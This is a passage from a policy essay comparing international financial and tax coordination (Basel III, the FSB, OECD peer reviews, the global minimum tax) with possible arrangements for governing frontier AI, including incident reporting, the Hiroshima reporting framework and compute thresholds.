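| Higher capital minimum (2010) | January 2013 | January 2014 | January 2014, under EU law | January 2014 for the largest banks |
| Final package (2017) | January 2022, later moved to January 2023 because of the pandemic | January 2025 for most of it | Planned for January 2027 | No final rule by October 2025 |

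The most disputed part of the final package concerns banks that calculate risk weights with their own models. Some of these models produced much lower figures than the standard weights, so the committee ruled that a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the standard figure. If the bank in the example had a model that gave $35 billion instead of $61 billion, it would need only $2.45 billion of capital without this floor. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets to 0.725 × $61 billion = $44.2 billion and its capital requirement to about $3.1 billion.

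Frontier AI companies also judge the danger of their products partly with their own tests. A common AI standard would therefore raise the question that delayed Basel III, which is how far a regulator should trust a company's own estimate of its risks. Bank supervisors could compare banks' internal models with standard risk weights, but AI regulators have no agreed equivalent.

In *Progress in implementation of G20 financial regulatory reforms* (2019), the FSB gave three reasons why members had missed agreed dates: slow domestic law-making, regulated firms' trouble adjusting, and concerns about how quickly other jurisdictions were moving. A government with such concerns has a reason to wait, and its delay gives others a reason to wait too. This is a milder form of the temptation to race. Public reviews help by showing each government what the others have done, but they can also confirm its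 concerns about delays elsewhere.

Worried by the delays, the G20 asked for a review of how the FSB encourages and monitors implementation. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair and former vice chair for supervision at the US Federal Reserve, led the review. His interim report found that members had not achieved full, timely and consistent implementation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* (2025). Some FSB members feared that delays and differences between countries could themselves create risk. In October 2025, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 that the FSB would shift its focus from writing policy to monitoring and helping with implementation, according to the FSB's (2025) summary of his letter.

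Quarles's final report came out in October 2026. According to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on Reuters, the report attributes most of the failure to national circumstances, such as differences in law, market structure and political capacity. But the report also faults the FSB for sometimes failing to account for these circumstances in its recommendations. For emerging risks, it advises the FSB to start with high-level principles and add detailed requirements only as understanding improves.

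That is sensible advice for a technology that changes within months, but high-level principles, though quicker to agree on, are much harder to check. Reviewers could tell who had adopted Basel III because it set numerical requirements. By contrast, every G20 member received a perfect score for its New Delhi promise on AI, which shows how hard such principles are to check.

A more specific standard lets reviewers identify who falls short, because it sets out what each jurisdiction needs to have. In October 2026 the FSB published a review of 19 jurisdictions' arrangements for emergency public funding, which keeps a large failing bank supplied with cash while authorities restructure it. Only the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong complied fully, and the other 15 fell short, according to Dünya's *FSB'den 19 ülkeye uyarı*, a Turkish report.

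### What the FSB did about frontier AI in 2026

In April 2026 the FSB was gathering information from its members about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security weaknesses in software. It wanted to share its findings so that regulators and central bankers could judge the risk of autonomous cyberattacks (Claims Journal, 2026). Tiff Macklem, the Bank of Canada governor who heads the FSB committee that monitors risks, said officials had "work to do" to assess how serious the danger was compared with others, such as private credit and the energy crisis.

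A month later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic would brief FSB members on the weaknesses Mythos was finding in the financial system. Bailey had requested the briefing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. Reuters could not immediately verify the plan (Palyekar, 2026, *Anthropic to brief Financial Stability Board on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*). If the briefing went ahead, Anthropic had agreed to it voluntarily, whereas a bank would have had much less choice about a similar request from its supervisor.

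On 10 June the FSB put out a draft of 12 recommended practices for financial firms that adopt AI, and asked for comments by 22 July. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) divides them into three groups:

- Practices 1 to 4 concern the whole firm. Its board should set the approach to AI, make clear who is responsible for what, include AI in the firm's risk management, and keep staff skills up to date.
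- Practices 5 to 10 concern each use of AI, from the first risk assessment and the choice of a model to data quality, explainability, performance tests and human oversight.
- Practices 11 and 12 concern cyber risk and dependence on outside suppliers, including what happens if many firms rely on the same one.

The FSB calls its list of practices a "menu" and says it does not intend to set an international standard. A small insurer that uses AI to sort its post can ignore most of the list, while a global bank that uses AI in a critical function should do more. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), the FSB did not develop the practices for frontier AI risks, although some would help firms deal with those risks.

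Even a voluntary list of practices can influence banks. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden lawyers expect the practices to influence supervisors and advise financial firms to compare their own arrangements with the list. A bank examiner can ask why a bank has no record of where it uses AI, and the bank has to take the question seriously because the examiner's agency can impose requirements on it. The list would have less influence on a company that no FSB member supervises.

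In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors dated 28 August, Bailey called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern for financial stability. He argued that an attack could spread through shared technology suppliers and that weak defences in one country could harm others. He also wrote that "many jurisdictions do not have the protocols in place" to manage how companies develop, release and deploy frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*.

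In the letter, Bailey asked governments to make the safe release of models a priority "on a global basis". He asked financial firms to prepare for disruption at several companies at once, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from bare hardware after a serious attack.

The FSB could directly follow up only the second request. It was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise" (FSB, 2026). This meant studying how financial firms can safely use frontier models for cyber defence and how they can recover from severe disruption, according to InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026). The ministers and governors who received the letter ended their meeting without a joint communiqué, so they gave no collective answer to the first request.

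The FSB published the final practices on 15 October, four months after the draft. They are stricter than the draft about agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. Firms should define when an agent must stop and ask a person for approval, and should have people oversee riskier uses more closely, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now tells firms that agents "do not reason like humans".

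Four months is very fast compared with Basel III. The FSB could move quickly because no parliament had to pass anything and no bank had to raise money. It also had the support of the American G20 presidency, which had asked for the report, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026). That same year, the presidency pressed other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The two requests are compatible because the FSB already existed and was dealing with AI in its own sector.

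### Rules for banks that use AI and for companies that build it

A bank that uses a frontier model needs different rules from the company that trained it. The bank should know where it uses the model, check the model's output, and have a plan for when the model fails. The developer has to decide whether the model is safe to train further or release. Even if a bank follows all 12 practices, a criminal can still use the same model to attack it.

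Members of the Financial Stability Board can impose rules on banks. For example, the European Central Bank told eurozone banks to present a plan by 31 October for dealing with the threats from new AI models, according to Hindustan Times. It could not have given Anthropic or OpenAI a similar instruction about how they train or release models, because it does not supervise them.

Financial authorities have some indirect influence over AI developers. Under the FSB's practice on suppliers, banks should examine an AI provider's performance, transparency and data quality. A developer that wants banks as customers has a reason to cooperate, and large banks could demand test results in their contracts. But a developer with many other customers may refuse, and a bank that fears falling behind its competitors may buy the model anyway.

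Laws in the European Union and Britain go further by allowing financial authorities to oversee technology companies, such as cloud providers, that the financial system critically depends on. An AI developer could come under these laws if enough banks relied on it. Even then, the authorities would check the reliability of its service to banks and would not decide whether it may train a more dangerous model.

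### Whether AI has the supervisors that Basel needs

Gabriela Ramos, formerly the OECD's chief of staff and its sherpa to the G20, sees a more basic difficulty in the lack of comparable national authorities for AI. The Basel Committee works, she argues in IPS Journal, because it brings together officials with roughly the same mandate and responsibilities, whereas few countries have an AI ministry, and those that exist cannot investigate or punish companies. She still supports an international AI body and wants national institutions to develop alongside it.

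Her objection applies less to drafting a standard than to the later steps of the Basel procedure, adoption and review. Countries without an AI supervisor can still send experts to help with the draft. But a Basel delegate goes home to an agency that can often write the rule, inspect banks and punish those that break it. An AI delegate may go home to a research institute or a ministry's digital department, and would have to persuade someone else to act. Reviewers would have little to compare with the standard in a country with no rule and no inspector.

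Ramos's description is broadly right, but it leaves out two authorities with real powers. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models, demand information from them and test their models. China's internet regulator can require a security assessment before a company offers certain generative AI services to the public. But the Chinese regulator's mandate also includes policing political content, which a European counterpart would not want in a common standard.

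The closest thing to a Basel Committee for AI is a network of government institutes that test advanced models. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States established it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as reflecting a closer focus on how to measure what advanced AI can do.

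The members of the international network of AI safety institutes have the technical skill that a drafting committee needs, and their work on common measurement could become a standard for testing frontier models. But most of them lack a supervisor's powers. Britain's AISI tests models that companies agree to provide. It cannot order changes, issue a fine, block a release or compel a developer to hand over a model. The European Union is an exception because the Commission office that represents it also enforces the AI Act. The network cannot give its members powers that their own governments have not granted. China, which has its own frontier developers, is not a member.

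| Step | Bank capital | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | G20 leaders set a deadline in 2009 | No comparable G20 mandate; Britain wants one in 2027 |
| Finding gaps | FSB | FSB, for risks to the financial system only |
| Writing the standard | Basel Committee | The institutes' network shares test methods |
| Applying it | Bank supervisors with legal powers | The EU and China have such powers; most testing institutes do not |
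| Published review | Grades for each member | No common standard to grade against |

The Basel Committee's history is a partial answer to Ramos. Central bank governors set up the committee in 1974, and it did not produce its first common capital standard until 1988. In between, members exchanged information and worked out who was responsible for banks that operated across borders. There is therefore precedent for a network that begins with shared measurements. However, the Basel members could already supervise banks when they started, and AI changes a great deal in much less than fourteen years.

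Relying on home-country supervisors could also reduce how many countries need a full supervisor. Under the Basel standards, the supervisor in a bank's home country checks capital for the whole group, including its foreign branches. If AI followed this pattern, only the handful of countries with frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China, would need a full supervisor, instead of almost every country. The rest would need enough expertise to judge whether the home supervisor was doing its job.

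The arrangement would then depend heavily on the US government, which has shown it can influence the release of a model. *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* (Seers, 2026) describes the US administration's tightly controlled rollout of Mythos, which at one point excluded everyone but US nationals. Foreign bank supervisors worried about Mythos had no common standard for judging that decision and no agreed right to see the tests behind it.

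## Company reporting and peer review through the OECD

Foreign regulators who cannot see an American company's tests can still read what the company publishes about itself. The OECD collects these reports from AI developers. It also organises reviews in which governments examine one another's laws on subjects such as bribery and tax, but it has no such review for frontier AI.

### What the Hiroshima questionnaire asks

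The Hiroshima code of conduct lists 11 voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI, including reducing risks before and after release, publishing what a system can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, and protecting systems against intruders. G7 ministers adopted the code in December 2023 as part of a wider package. In 2024 they asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies apply it, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

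The OECD responded in February 2025 by launching a questionnaire with 39 questions. Its seven sections cover finding risks, managing them, publishing information, internal governance, labelling AI-made content, safety research, and benefits to society. In the original version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, developers explain how they test whether a model is fit to leave development and whether they use outside experts. They also describe how they restrict access to the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model.

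A company can answer all of this without revealing how dangerous its models are. The questions cover whether it publishes the results of its safety tests, how it records incidents and how it shares information about them, but not the results themselves or the number of incidents.

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It combines multiple-choice and written answers, separates companies that build models from those that only use them, and covers AI agents. The OECD mainly wanted to make reporting easier for small firms.

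### Who reports, and what the OECD checks

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. Google took part in the first round, according to a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and probably in the second. More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026), but only about 20 of them had reported by the end of November. Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among those that had not.

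Meta and xAI appear in neither round. Chinese developers are not eligible, because an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has signed up to the OECD's AI Recommendation. The 2026 list includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how much of frontier AI the framework covers.

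The OECD's staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Organisations vouch for the accuracy of their own answers and are supposed to report at least every 12 months.

The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving false information or acting against its own report. But nobody checks the substance of the reports, so the OECD would have to learn of a falsehood from a journalist, a regulator or a former employee. Missed deadlines are easier to spot. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025, so its next one was late by the end of November 2026.

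### What the reports contain

For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. A reader comparing two developers' safety tests might therefore find a company policy in one report and details of a single product in the other.

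Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some developers of the largest models relied heavily on links to their own documents, which they can change after reporting. The researchers observe that companies under intense scrutiny, which have the most capacity to give detail, may give less of it.

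The study was published by the Brookings Institution, which receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one contributor had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out. These ties make its criticisms more credible. The study still finds value in the questionnaire, since filling it in helped some companies find gaps and clarify who was responsible for what. It recommends that companies say which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who did the work, and what they found.

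The OECD's own analysis of the first 20 reports was more favourable, but it also found that they were sometimes hard to compare. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants strongly objected to any ranking because it could penalise honesty and deter others from joining. The objection is reasonable as long as nobody checks the answers, since a frank company would score worse than one that hid its problems, but it would be much weaker with outside checks.

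Climate reporting offers a more hopeful precedent. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies first reported emissions inconsistently, then followed a common voluntary framework, and finally faced legal duties. When Britain required listed companies to report emissions in their annual reports, they cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. The precedent may not fully carry over to AI, because the cuts came with a legal duty and emissions can be counted in tonnes.

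Saeri and colleagues also compared the public documents of 200 large companies with a list of 24 AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The sample leaves out several leading developers because their shares are not publicly traded. Even so, the gap suggests that companies will write about familiar risks if they can choose what to report. The researchers want reporting frameworks to cover which risks a company faces and what it does about each one.

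### One round of an anti-bribery review

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, a 1997 treaty, obliges countries to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials for business. The United States had banned such bribery in 1977 and wanted its competitors' governments to do the same. More than 40 countries have joined, including Brazil and South Africa, which are not OECD members. Their officials review each country in turn through a Working Group on Bribery.

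A review goes roughly as follows:

1. The country answers a questionnaire about its laws, investigations and penalties, with extra questions about its own situation.
2. Two other member countries supply examiners, usually prosecutors or legal officials, who study the answers with OECD staff.
3. The examiners visit for several days. They meet ministries, police, prosecutors and judges, and also companies, lawyers, journalists and campaigners, who may contradict the official account.
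4. The examiners and OECD staff draft a report with recommendations, and the country comments on it.
5. The whole working group debates the draft in Paris, adopts it and publishes it.
6. The country reports back, normally within two years, and the group decides which recommendations it has carried out.

The working group adopts the report by consensus minus one, so the country under review can dispute the text and have its objections recorded but cannot block it. The G20 and the FSB use ordinary consensus, which would let a government veto criticism of itself.

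The group cannot fine anyone, but if a country does too little, the group can demand more reports, write to the country's ministers, send a delegation to its capital, or warn publicly that its companies may need closer scrutiny.

Britain's experience is good evidence that peer review can work. In December 2006 British prosecutors dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, a defence company, after the government raised national security concerns. The OECD's working group on bribery ordered an extra review and in 2008 publicly criticised Britain for failing to modernise its bribery law. Parliament passed a new law in 2010, which made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery. British law reformers and campaigners had also wanted a new law, so the review was not the only cause. The G20's record on AI contains no comparable case.

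The group can do little when a powerful member changes its mind, as the United States later did. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American foreign-bribery law, arguing that it hurt the country's competitiveness. The convention bars members from letting national economic interest influence such cases, but the other members had no penalty to impose. The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under narrower guidelines.

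An AI review on this model would examine governments, not developers. Examiners could ask whether a country requires developers to report incidents, whether officials read the reports, and whether anyone has punished a company for hiding an incident. They could also meet developers and compare what they hear with the companies' Hiroshima reports, which would give those reports their first outside check. Governments would first have to agree on duties specific enough to review.

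### How different laws can meet one standard

The official commentary on the Anti-Bribery Convention calls for countries' measures to be functionally equivalent, so no country has to abandon basic principles of its own legal system. Germany, for example, does not hold companies criminally liable. The convention allows this as long as Germany can punish companies with other effective, proportionate and deterrent penalties, which German authorities do through administrative fines. An examiner looks at how large the fines are and how often companies pay them, and doesn't object to their being administrative.

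The same method could work for reports of serious AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires such reports, and an accompanying voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires them.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models |
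| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline for the first report | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | Within 5 days under the code | No duty to report |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

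Many of these differences would not matter to an examiner. An emergency office can receive reports as well as an AI office can, if it has staff who understand them. The deadlines differ, but a common standard could set an outer limit of 15 days and require faster notice when lives are in danger.

The difference over theft is more serious. If an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model and nobody has yet been harmed, a developer that follows the European code must tell the AI Office within five days. California's law counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the state might not learn of it until somebody had used the model in an attack. The two laws are therefore not equivalent on this point if the common standard is meant to warn governments in time to prevent harm, though they come much closer if it is meant to help people learn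 from accidents afterwards.

Governments would therefore have to agree on what incident reports are for before anyone could judge whether their reporting rules are equivalent. They would also need a shared definition of an incident, and the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* is an early attempt at common terms. California law already allows the state's emergency office to let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The law has no similar provision for European rules.

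### How the 15% minimum tax spread

Tax is the largest test of whether the OECD can coordinate rules far beyond its own members. The OECD works on tax through the Inclusive Framework, which it set up with the G20 so that other countries could join on an equal footing. The framework had 148 members by March 2026, according to the OECD's *Keynote address to EU Tax Symposium* (2026). In October 2021, more than 135 of them agreed to a plan with two parts. Pillar One would give a larger share of the tax on the biggest companies' profits to the countries where those companies have customers. Pillar Two sets a minimum tax rate of 15% for corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

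Members did not have to adopt the minimum tax themselves. They had to accept that others would apply it, and three rules decide who collects. Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 9%. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and equipment, the missing tax is

(15% − 9%) × €100 million = €6 million.

The low-tax country can collect the €6 million itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can share it under the undertaxed profits rule.

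A low-tax country therefore gains little by refusing to adopt the minimum tax, because the company still pays the €6 million, but to another government. This changes governments' incentives without inspections or fines. By August 2026 more than 60 countries had put the minimum tax into effect, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

### The American exemption

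American negotiators supported the 2021 agreement, but Congress never wrote it into law. On 20 January 2025, Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors and companies from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American firms. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exclude groups with an American parent from that rule and from the income inclusion rule, on the grounds that existing American taxes were robust enough. Congress then dropped the retaliatory tax.

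The Inclusive Framework turned the G7 deal into a "side-by-side" package, which 147 countries and jurisdictions had agreed to by 5 January 2026. Any country with a suitable tax system can apply for the same treatment, but only the United States had qualified by that date, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026). American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they earn their profits (EY, 2026).

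If the €100 million in the example belongs to an American group, the low-tax country can still collect its €6 million. But if it chooses not to, no other country may collect the money under the global rules. The United States taxes its companies' foreign income at about 14%, according to Armitage and Perez (2026) in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, but it applies that tax to their foreign income as a whole, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another. A low-tax country can therefore once again hope to attract American profits by taxing them lightly.

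OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann called the package a "landmark decision" in *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (OECD, 2026). Critics say it exempts powerful multinationals and shifts the momentum for reform to the United Nations (RegFollower, 2026), whose members are negotiating their own tax convention. The package kept the minimum tax in place for everyone else, and it includes a stocktake to check whether the exemption distorts competition. But the critics are right that the country with the most power to retaliate got terms that no other country had at the time.

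The framework has since made its checks on members stricter. Until now, countries have assessed for themselves whether their minimum-tax laws match the common rules. Peer reviews will replace those self-assessments, and the framework published the method for them on 11 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026). Early adopters have a three-year transitional period to start the process.

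Pillar One has fared much worse. Talks had stalled, although an OECD official saw renewed interest in April (Bloomberg Law, *Countries More Interested in Digital Tax Talks, OECD Official Says*, 2026). In October, members asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work (Pinner, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, 2026). Meanwhile, some countries tax digital services on their own, and the United States has used tariffs and the threat of a retaliatory tax to discourage them.

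### What an American exemption would mean for AI

An exemption for American companies, like the one in the tax deal, would weaken rules on frontier AI far more than it weakened the minimum tax. The tax still covers large groups from Europe, Japan and elsewhere. Most frontier developers are American, so a rule that excluded them would apply mainly to Chinese companies and a few others, such as Mistral. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept such a rule.

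The tax deal also suggests which AI rules Washington might tolerate. Washington accepted a country's taxes on profits earned within its borders, but rejected rules that let foreign governments tax an American group's profits elsewhere. By analogy, a duty to report incidents that harm a country's own residents should be easier to defend than a foreign limit on how a company trains models in Texas. The European Union already applies its AI Act to models on its market wherever the developer is based. Washington might still oppose a reporting duty, because it has fought digital services taxes, which also apply to business within a country's borders.

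AI rules would also lack the incentive that helped the minimum tax spread. A country that collects a top-up tax keeps the money, but a country that tests a model pays for work that makes every country safer. Governments that want others to join would have to create a different reward or penalty.

Functional equivalence could let the United States join legitimately under its own rules, if they produced results comparable to a common standard. It could also disguise an exemption. In the tax case, the G7 accepted the American system as good enough before any peer review had compared its results with those of the common rules. Governments negotiating on AI could insist that the review come first and that members adopt its findings by consensus minus one, so that the United States could not veto a finding that its rules fell short. It could still threaten tariffs against countries that acted on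 the finding.

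## What a common rule on compute must measure and verify

A regulator has to take much of a company's safety report on trust. Compute is easier to check from outside, because training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a large supply of electricity.

### Why regulators turn to compute

Training data, algorithms and finished models are harder to control than compute because people can copy them and send them abroad unnoticed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that set compute apart. Outsiders can detect it, since large training runs draw a lot of power. Suppliers can refuse to sell it to particular buyers. Regulators can also count it, and the count is a rough guide to what a model can do.

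Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The key chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield and others estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips is one of the most advanced AI chips, so a rule could leave phones, laptops and almost all other electronics alone.

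The comparison with nuclear material is limited because chips, unlike uranium, do not give off radiation that border detectors can pick up. The chip supply chain may also become less concentrated. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in some chipmaking equipment and another that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

A complete rule on compute would have five parts:

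1. a threshold that determines which training runs or data centres it covers
2. a register of advanced chips and the data centres that hold them
3. a duty on owners to report large clusters of chips and large training runs
4. verification of what owners report
5. a response when somebody breaks the rule

### The thresholds in force

The laws now in force or about to take effect use different compute thresholds, including 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which is ten times as much.

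| Law | Training compute | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²³ FLOP | A sign that a model which can generate language, images or video is "general-purpose", with basic duties |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify the Commission, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| California | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | "Frontier model" status, with the heaviest duties on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
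| New York, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties |

The 10²³ figure comes from guidelines and is not an absolute rule, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Act itself sets the 10²⁵ figure, but a company can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). California's figure includes later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model).

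None of these governments has a technical way to check the totals independently. Ansari found that Europe's threshold and the former US federal threshold both relied on self-reported figures from developers.

### Two ways to count a training run

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to calculate training compute, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware.

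The architecture method uses the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words it learns from. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

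6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This model would be above the European systemic-risk threshold and below the Californian one. The formula also reproduces one of the Commission's examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they actually achieve, and the running time in seconds. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend time waiting for data from one another, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. The total is

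10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 40% is the least certain number. At 30% the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10²⁵. All three results are on the same side of both thresholds, so this uncertainty matters only for models close to a threshold. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 H100-hours amount to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies the chips ran at about half their top speed.

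Using both methods helps an inspector because they rely on different records. The architecture method needs the developer's technical documents, while the hardware method needs data-centre logs, which an inspector can compare with electricity bills. A company that understated its training data would have to explain how it used its chips for the rest of the 90 days.

Governments would still have to agree on how to count compute. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so a rule should specify the precision or state that it doesn't matter. It should also specify whether failed runs count. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the European guidelines include a larger model's compute in the total for a small model that learned by imitating it, a technique called distillation. As with a common test format, every regulator gains if the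 others count the same way. The OECD or the network of testing institutes could draft a counting standard even if governments disagreed about the threshold.

### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, a developer could match the 200-billion-parameter model two years later with a ninth of the compute, about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below the European threshold.

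The decline may not be steady. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another such invention could make a threshold obsolete with little warning.

Meanwhile, Ansari reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, a 16-fold increase over two years. Over that time, a regulator who wants to keep covering the same capabilities would have to lower a 10²⁵ threshold to about 1.1 × 10²⁴, while one who wants to keep covering only the few largest models would have to raise it to 1.6 × 10²⁶. These two thresholds would be 144 times apart. Governments that agree to "update" a threshold may therefore want to move it in opposite directions.

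In Europe the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany pushed for this to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026, people in the field expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, and the Commission had still not committed to a change. A higher threshold would reduce paperwork for developers whose models are no longer exceptional. It could also exempt a model as dangerous as one the law covered two years earlier.

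The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. Article 51, reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, requires it to do so when necessary, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. An international rule would need a similar way to update its threshold, because a threshold set by consensus could be out of date by the time members agreed on it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel choose the new threshold by tracking how models score on a broad set of tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best, the panel could lower the threshold. This would tie the threshold to evidence, but because the tests are imprecise, the proposal includes a substantial safety margin.

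Compute used after training is harder to deal with. A finished model can work on a question for longer, or try it many times and keep the best answer. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. An answer with a million tokens of reasoning would take the 200-billion-parameter model about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a thousand such attempts would take 4 × 10²⁰. Those thousand attempts would use less than 0.002% of the compute used to train the model, but they may solve problems that a single short attempt would not. A threshold on training compute does not account for this difference.

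Fine-tuning also takes little compute, typically less than 1% of what the original training used, according to research cited by Ansari. Ansari found no comprehensive framework for governing the compute that models use after training. A training threshold is still useful for deciding which models to test first, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, so a regulator also needs a way to examine models below it.

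### Chip registers and reports from owners

In Belfield's plan for a register, every advanced AI chip gets a unique identity, and its makers, sellers and resellers report each transfer until the chip is destroyed. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is responsible, which gives each company a reason to check its buyers. Because a frontier data centre needs so many chips, random audits would probably reveal a large diversion without inspectors having to find every chip.

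Belfield thinks a basic register could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. His list dates from 2024 and would now need to include newer owners of large data centres, such as xAI. Chinese chipmakers would be missing unless China took part.

A register of new sales also omits chips that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police locate these, and would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of top speed, they would take about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the level above which the proposal requires official approval for a training run, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which it bans training. The limit therefore does much more to prevent banned runs than to reveal smaller,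 unapproved ones.

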